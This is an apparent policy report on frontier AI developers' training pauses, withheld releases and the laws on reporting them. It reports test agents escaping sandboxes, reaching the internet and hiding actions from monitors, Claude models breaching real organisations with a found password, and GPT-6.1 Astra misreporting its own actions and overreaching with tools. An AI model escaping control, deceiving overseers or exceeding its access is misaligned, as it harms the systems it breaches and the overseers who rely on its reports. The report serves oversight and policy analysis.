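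### OpenAI's two pauses

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI told the public on 18 August, in a post that described the two weeks in the past tense without giving their start or end dates.

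"Two-week pause" was also too simple a description. Some smaller runs had already resumed, while a significant number of workloads involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. These were sensible aims, but the company did not say what results would be good enough to start the run.

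On 26 August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) still described the largest run as on hold. OpenAI started the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. An outsider can work out from these dates that the hold lasted at least ten days, but not when it began.

OpenAI disclosed its September pause faster and explained the restart much better. Within a week of a research model reaching the internet, the company announced that it had stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started on 20 September, the date IT之家 gave for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without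 Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably a misprint, since OpenAI would otherwise have waited 18 days before stopping.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and pass messages between environments that should have been isolated from each other.

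One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on systems that rely on popular web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but that no new version had come out at the time.

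OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, barred internet access during frontier training, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It reported that the agents had found no way online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. The word "trivially" weakens this assurance considerably, because a persistent model might still get online by a difficult route. A stronger test would have required outside testers to try to escape for a fixed period without succeeding.

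The assurance also depends on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported in a pilot review that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They did this work earlier in the year, so it does not show that the monitors were faulty on 1 October. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

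The public heard about the restart only on 23 October. For 22 days, anyone who had read about the pause had reason to believe it was still in force. OpenAI could have announced on 1 October that training had resumed and waited to describe the security flaws, since Brotli's users needed time to update.

### Withheld releases

When a company says it has cancelled a release, anyone can check whether customers can use the model, but outsiders still have to rely on the company for the reason. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and that it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. In the remarks thezvi quotes, Jain did not say how large the change was.

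Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That may well be true, but it makes the case harder to interpret, since a company has commercial reasons to drop a product worse than the one it already sells. If OpenAI had published a limit on deception beforehand, outsiders could tell whether it would also have withheld a model that was equally deceptive but much more useful.

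The cancellation applied to one version of the model. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. The company said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models in its September training pause. Without that explanation, many readers would have assumed the cancellation and the pause were the same event, since the announcements came about a week apart.

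Selected partners had access to Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it, and an unauthorised group also gained access on the day of the announcement in April, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. The blog also reports that Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

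But Anthropic's staff only started using the model in February, and any developer needs some time between first internal use and release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and nobody called that a halt. To know how much of the four months was extra caution, an outsider would need the release date Anthropic had planned before it saw what Mythos could do.

### Anthropic's suspended tests

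On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 31 August, the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

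More details came out on 26 October, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes four models that got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The test environment, which an outside partner helped to run, had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. An early version of one model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and read a person's private data.

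Reuters called these failures previously undisclosed, but some of them may be the same ones Anthropic announced in July. Anthropic named none of the organisations on either occasion, so readers cannot match the two accounts. It could have let readers do so without identifying the victims by giving each incident a number and using that number in every later document.

Suspending a dangerous test removes the risk that the test will harm someone but, unlike other halts, leaves the developer knowing less about what its models can do. The developer should therefore list in its notice the models that will miss a test, describe what will replace it, and state whether the models' release has to wait.

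### One delay in two documents

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public files a form called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the share markets. The form includes a prospectus describing the company's business and risks. Anthropic had announced a confidential draft in June. The public version was 335 pages long, with nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

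Those risks included a delay that had already happened. Anthropic had "recently" postponed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) pointed out that the company did not identify the model, give the dates, or say whether the launch date would change.

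The shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The essay also gave a fuller account of a delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was now meant to improve the alignment of its models as well as the security of their weights.

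These are probably two compatible accounts of the same delay, since six weeks is more than a month. But an investor who had read only the prospectus would have thought the delay was purely a security project. Either Anthropic added alignment as a reason after 26 October, or it left that reason out of the prospectus.

Several news outlets also reported that Anthropic had "paused training". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) said the company wanted better protection before "continuing the training process". But if the run was due to start in November, there was no run to continue in October. The difference matters for safety because a company that stops a run halfway has to guard a partly trained model, which doesn't exist if the run was only postponed.

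Even the essay leaves the length of the delay uncertain. A move from November to January could mean a delay as short as the six-week minimum or as long as 13 weeks, if the start slipped from November 1 to January 31. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

The essay disclosed two further halts. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it could run more tests. Rojas gives no dates for either halt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the release pause had either ended by then or applied to other models.

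The two documents also differ in tone. In September, Amodei (2026) had urged developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the prospectus treated such pacing as something for the whole industry and played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Five weeks later, the company described a slowdown it had undertaken alone. Lawyers write most of a prospectus, so its tone is weak evidence of what a company intends. Still, the two documents would lead a reader to different predictions about whether Anthropic would halt again.

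### What securities law adds

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an important false statement or omits important information that the law required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas if they sue over an ordinary public statement, such as an essay, they generally have to show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. The disclosure in the prospectus is therefore the best evidence that Anthropic postponed something, and even Tech Trenches, which is very critical of the company, accepts it for this reason.

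A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A delay in pretraining could easily be material for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits.

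Anthropic also warned that its directors must weigh the company's public-benefit purpose and the people its work affects, and that this may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). These warnings may make future halts easier, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim they were not warned.

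But securities law protects investors, not the people a model might harm. A company may have to disclose that a halt could reduce its revenue, yet investors can judge that risk without knowing the test results or the conditions for resuming. A halt that costs the company little may not be material, even if it was a response to serious danger. Disclosures can also be hard to find in a long document. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

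After the offering, the law does not require a company to announce every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue for pure silence under a central part of the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue if an omission makes what the company did say misleading. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, so it had no prospectus in which to report its pauses.

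### The objection that nobody can check

The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened. It argues that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day the run starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough.

This objection is largely right. If Anthropic had always intended to start in January, it could still have announced a delay from November, and outsiders could not have told the difference. The legal risk of lying in a prospectus makes that unlikely. But training runs also start late for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished data. Even a truthful announcement would not show that the November date was realistic, or that Anthropic lost anything by waiting.

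"Nobody outside" may be a slight exaggeration, because METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, and could perhaps have seen the training schedule. A sentence from METR confirming the November date would have answered much of the criticism.

The blog's other complaints are weaker. It points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. But a delay in pretraining would not hold up models Anthropic had already trained, and Amodei did not claim otherwise. The blog also notes how often Anthropic's warnings coincide with its launches and financing, but concedes that it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

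Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't settle whether the delay was costly, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Amodei calls the delay a substantial sacrifice. He argues that a few months is usually the most that separates one American developer from another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He also reports moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after first moving dozens.

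This argument has some support from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks bring as much progress as about 12 weeks did a year earlier, or 8 to 18 weeks across the range. But faster research also lets Anthropic recover more of the lost time through the smaller projects it has continued.

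OpenAI similarly reports that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", in addition to the computing power its monitoring uses. It says it now isolates risky work more strictly, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. Outsiders cannot check most of this, but anyone can now examine the public record of the Brotli flaw and the new version of the software.

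In the November essay, Amodei also argues that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A good record is a reason to take the next announcement seriously, but it can't show whether a particular halt took place. Amodei concedes in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

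### A notice that outsiders could check

The original date is the hardest fact to prove afterwards. A developer can prepare by depositing its training schedule in the same way as its evaluation plan, before it has any reason to change the dates. If Anthropic had posted a cryptographic hash of its schedule in September, it could now reveal the file, and anyone could confirm that the run had been due in November. Rivals would have learned nothing from the hash in the meantime. The hash would not prove that the schedule was realistic, but a company that deposited a schedule for every run would soon have a record of how often it kept to its dates.

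An assessor with internal access could check the rest. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, so the assessor should be able to tell from the computing logs whether a run of that size has started. The assessor could also check that the developer had not moved the work into "smaller-scale research", if the notice states how much computing power such research may use.

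The developer should publish the notice on the day of the halt, or as soon as it is safe to do so, and a second notice should announce the restart within a day or two. Together, the two notices should answer the questions in the first table. If publishing an exact date or a computing limit would help competitors, the developer can give it to the assessor and publish only the assessor's confirmation.

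The sample notice below is based on Anthropic's pretraining delay. Bold text marks facts that Anthropic never published, some of which it may not have settled.

> **Notice of a postponed training run, 30 November 2026**
>
> Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model (**unpublished: run number**) from November (**unpublished: day**) to January (**unpublished: day**) at the earliest, to improve model-weight security and alignment. It made the decision on (**unpublished: date**), and no specific incident prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues (**unpublished: limit on computing power**), and current products remain available. Pretraining can start when the safeguards and the latest models pass (**unpublished: tests and pass marks**). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with progress by January. (**Unpublished: name of assessor**) has checked the original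 schedule and the computing logs and found (**unpublished: result**). Anthropic will publish its next update on (**unpublished: date**).

None of the missing facts would help someone attack a model, except perhaps the details of the security tests, which Anthropic could describe in general terms. Anthropic still has until January to write down the tests and pass marks. These are the most urgent facts to publish, because they will be much less useful if Anthropic publishes them after seeing the results.

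## What the law requires developers to report, and when

None of the main AI laws required Anthropic to publish the facts missing from that notice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act has a section on the most capable models. These laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on models at release and tell officials about certain incidents. They require much less when an unreleased model has just crossed a warning line.

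### Whom the laws bind

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law concerns the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. To count, the incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

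New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definitions. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but amended the law to use revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois enacted its law in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

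| Law | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

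The information on Illinois penalties comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York apply their penalties only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face the fine.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Act requires every company that puts such a model on the EU market to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how to do this. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

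### Before training

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply protections, and review both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

A developer that ignores its own framework can be fined, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable. But this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a promise only to consider halting is almost impossible to break. The 30-day period is another weakness, because a developer could loosen a threshold, train past the old one and tell the public a month later.

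From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, but contains nothing about its models or tests. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing.

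In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power well ahead, the notice may be due before training starts. Signatories of the Code also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. None of these rules requires a developer to submit an evaluation plan for a particular training run.

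### During training and internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. New York and Illinois have almost the same rule, but there the state has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

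Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. With summaries due every three months, a developer could file one the day before its staff received a new model, announce the model six weeks later, and still have about seven weeks until the next summary was due. The California Legislature also did not specify which tests an assessment must include, or whether it must cover a checkpoint that staff are not yet using.

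The EU Code covers more of the training process. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in advance. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. Signatories also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and decide which levels are acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

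Signatories to the Code may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding protections or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again. This is the closest of these rules to a stopping rule, but the company chooses the risk levels and the margin and makes the judgement itself. The Code sets no fixed time limit for stopping, and signatories don't have to report each light evaluation to the AI Office when they run it.

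### After an incident

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The same | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | The new state office |
| Illinois | The same | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
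| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

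The reporting periods in New York and Illinois start early enough that a developer cannot postpone the deadline by investigating slowly, as a drug sponsor can under the FDA's 15-day rule. None of the three states makes individual reports public, but California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers catastrophic harm that has already happened, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

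OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company has reported no deaths or injuries, and the break-in began during a test of hacking ability. Lawyers could argue over whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to provoke deception. They could also dispute whether the model that reached the internet in September used deception, because exploiting a flaw in network settings is not necessarily deceptive.

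OpenAI has proposed a rule that would cover the July case. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, calls for developers to promptly notify any organisation in writing if a model circumvents that organisation's security without permission during development or testing, and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, but not the public.

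The EU's definition is uncertain for a different reason. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the definition was written for AI systems, the products people use, rather than for the models inside them. The institute argues that regulators should interpret the definition according to the law's purpose, because a purely literal reading could leave out the incidents the reporting duty is meant to catch.

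### At release and afterwards

All three states require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why.

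A model counts as released only when its developer gives it to outsiders mainly for purposes other than development or evaluation. A developer that cancels a model before release never has to publish a report on it. These laws therefore gave the public no right to see the test results that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

Under the EU Code, signatories give the AI Office a fuller Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they act in good faith and provide an interim report first. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

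SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York and Illinois have the same ban. If a developer announced that it had paused training to contain a dangerous model but secretly continued, California could seek a penalty. But a developer that said nothing about its training would not break this rule.

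From 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor will describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reasons for it. Since those requirements include following the company's own framework, the audit could reveal that a developer ignored its stopping rule. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Publication may still come many months after the decision described in the report.

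On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets out how verification organisations can assess models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. California has to certify the first of these verification organisations by January 2028. The laws provide for qualified assessors, but CIO Dive does not mention any requirement that developers hire them.

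Assessors have practical difficulty staying independent of developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. California's maximum fine for a violation is only two and a half times the value of those credits.

### How OpenAI fits its practice to the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one the EU Code requires. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks.

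| Rule | OpenAI's entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter evaluations at trigger points | It may run them "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or thinks the risk has changed | Any trigger tied to training compute or a training stage |
| Criteria for accepting risk | Three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with safety margins | The scores that correspond to each tier |
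| Proceeding or not | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high, unless further protections reduce it enough | Whether training must also stop |
| Report at release | One document serves as the EU Model Report and the California transparency report | How much of the EU version the public will see |
| Updates | A decision every six months on whether its most capable models need a new report | Whether a report will change, since OpenAI can skip an update if it plans to release a better model within a month |

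OpenAI sets the scores for its pre-deployment tests in advance, as a good evaluation plan should, but doesn't disclose them in its framework. Its final decision also rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider could therefore check whether OpenAI published a report, but would find it much harder to check whether a model should have failed.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document includes loss of control as a risk category, with tiers that depend partly on a model's ability to deceive and its potential to act without authorisation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of failings of this kind. However, OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it applies the document to internal-only models only "in some cases".

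### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, and its own Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". He doubts anyone could design a required risk report that an uncooperative developer couldn't easily game.

The criticism matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. A developer that puts its strictest promises in a separate document can break or withdraw them without violating the framework, although the ban on misleading statements still applies.

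Companies have good reasons to keep a separate voluntary policy. They would probably make fewer voluntary promises if each one could lead to a fine, and a separate policy lets them try stricter rules before committing to them legally. OpenAI also points out that its Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. Still, a developer with two frameworks should state which one contains its rules for halting and which one prevails if they conflict. Otherwise, readers may think a voluntary promise is legally binding.

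### What has to leave the company before release

In the running example, a checkpoint scored 31% on a test with a warning line of 28%. If the developer were a large company in California, it would not have to report the score to anyone outside the company that day. If it later included the score in an assessment of internal use, the state would receive a confidential summary, perhaps three months afterwards. The EU's AI Office might first see the result in the Model Report, and the public might see a summary of it at release.

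The developer also would not have to announce that it had stopped training. If the developer had included the 28% line in its legal framework, ignoring that line would have broken the law, but the state would have no routine way of finding out.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. Under these protections, an employee could reveal an interim result within days, but only if they are willing to risk their career. Developers share some results with governments and evaluators voluntarily, but they can stop.

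### Proposals for federal rules

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, summarised:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or approved third parties would test models and audit developers, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use.
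- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could stop work that failed to meet them.

The first principle would fill much of the gap before release, although the summary doesn't mention tests of checkpoints during a training run. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

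In September, Lehane called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted them to apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would give developers 15 days to report incidents. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill's definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and cover only systems offered to third parties, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

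The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would preserve stricter state laws, but its text has not appeared.

#### Capture by the largest companies

Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than their smaller rivals, and they have helped shape the debate over the rules. Lehane acknowledges the danger of entrenching incumbents, which the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses. But under that threshold, a new company with rich investors and little revenue could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework or report on internal use.

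#### Regulators who know too little

Amodei wrote in June that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He thought it was still unclear in 2023 and 2024 how AI risks would appear or how to test for them, so early laws might have achieved little. A lack of staff could cause similar problems now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that under one federal plan, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

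This is a serious objection to letting an agency decide which models are safe, but a weaker one to reporting duties, because reports would give regulators some of the information they lack. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but warns against overly broad powers.

#### Rivals abroad

Strict American rules could let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei replies that the US has enough of a lead, and enough other ways to slow China down, to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and supports three bills that Amodei favours to slow China down. The objection is strongest against long mandatory delays. Sending a regulator a confidential test result takes little time, although the regulator would have to protect it from foreign spies.

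### What could change next

Congress had not passed binding safety rules for frontier models as of 4 December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress.

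New York may not need another law. The legislature authorised the new office to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. From January, the office could propose that large developers report any crossed capability threshold or warning line in confidence within 72 hours, whether or not staff are using the model. Under such a rule, a state official would hear about a score like 31% by Friday morning, though a developer might argue in court that the rule exceeds the office's powers.

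## Reporting the evaluations at release

Even if New York required developers to report within 72 hours that a model had crossed a warning line, the reports would go to officials confidentially. Most people would still learn about a model's tests from the document its developer publishes at launch, which usually focuses on the finished model. Readers also need an account of the months before launch, including the tests that went badly and those that staff never ran, to know whether the developer kept to its plan.

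### What a release report should contain

The developer can start with its evaluation plan and fill in what happened with each planned test. Readers can then see whether staff dropped any.

| Part | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Planned tests | Every test in the plan, and whether staff ran, changed or dropped it |
| Checkpoints | Each version tested, when, and which safeguards were on |
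| Results | Scores with the number of tasks and the range of uncertainty, including repeat runs |
| Elicitation | Tools, attempts, computing time and any fine-tuning |
| Thresholds and decisions | The line in force before the test, the result, and who decided what |
| Halts | What stopped, for how long, and what evidence allowed it to restart |
| Deviation log | Every departure from the plan, with its date and reason |
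| Outside findings | The testers' own conclusions, the access they had, and who edited the text |
| Omissions | What kind of material the developer withheld, why, and who has seen it |

The developer should also give the date it stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic (2025) did this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October, so readers knew the evidence was at least 67 days old.

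Mistakes will turn up after publication, so the report needs a dated list of corrections with the old and new figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a list that shows one benchmark score changing from 70.7% to 70.6%. In a similar list in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had misconfigured its tests of health advice and revised Astra's scores, but it did not give the old scores next to the new ones, so readers can't tell how large the error was. OpenAI also removed a chart that it thought might confuse people. Both changes may have improved the card, but readers need the earlier version to judge that, which is why ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old entries.

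### The STREAM standard

Readers also need to know how each test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The three lead authors separately extended a checklist that a co-author had written for an earlier review of such tests. They then merged their drafts and revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Five people used a near-final version to grade two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording after their feedback.

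The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used |
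| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time allowed for studying the results, and disagreements |

A grader gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply when people grade the answers and three others when an AI model does.

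Under the criterion on ruling a danger in or out, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For the full point, it also has to give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and state whether it set them before or after running the test. In one example, a developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, and would lead to more testing.

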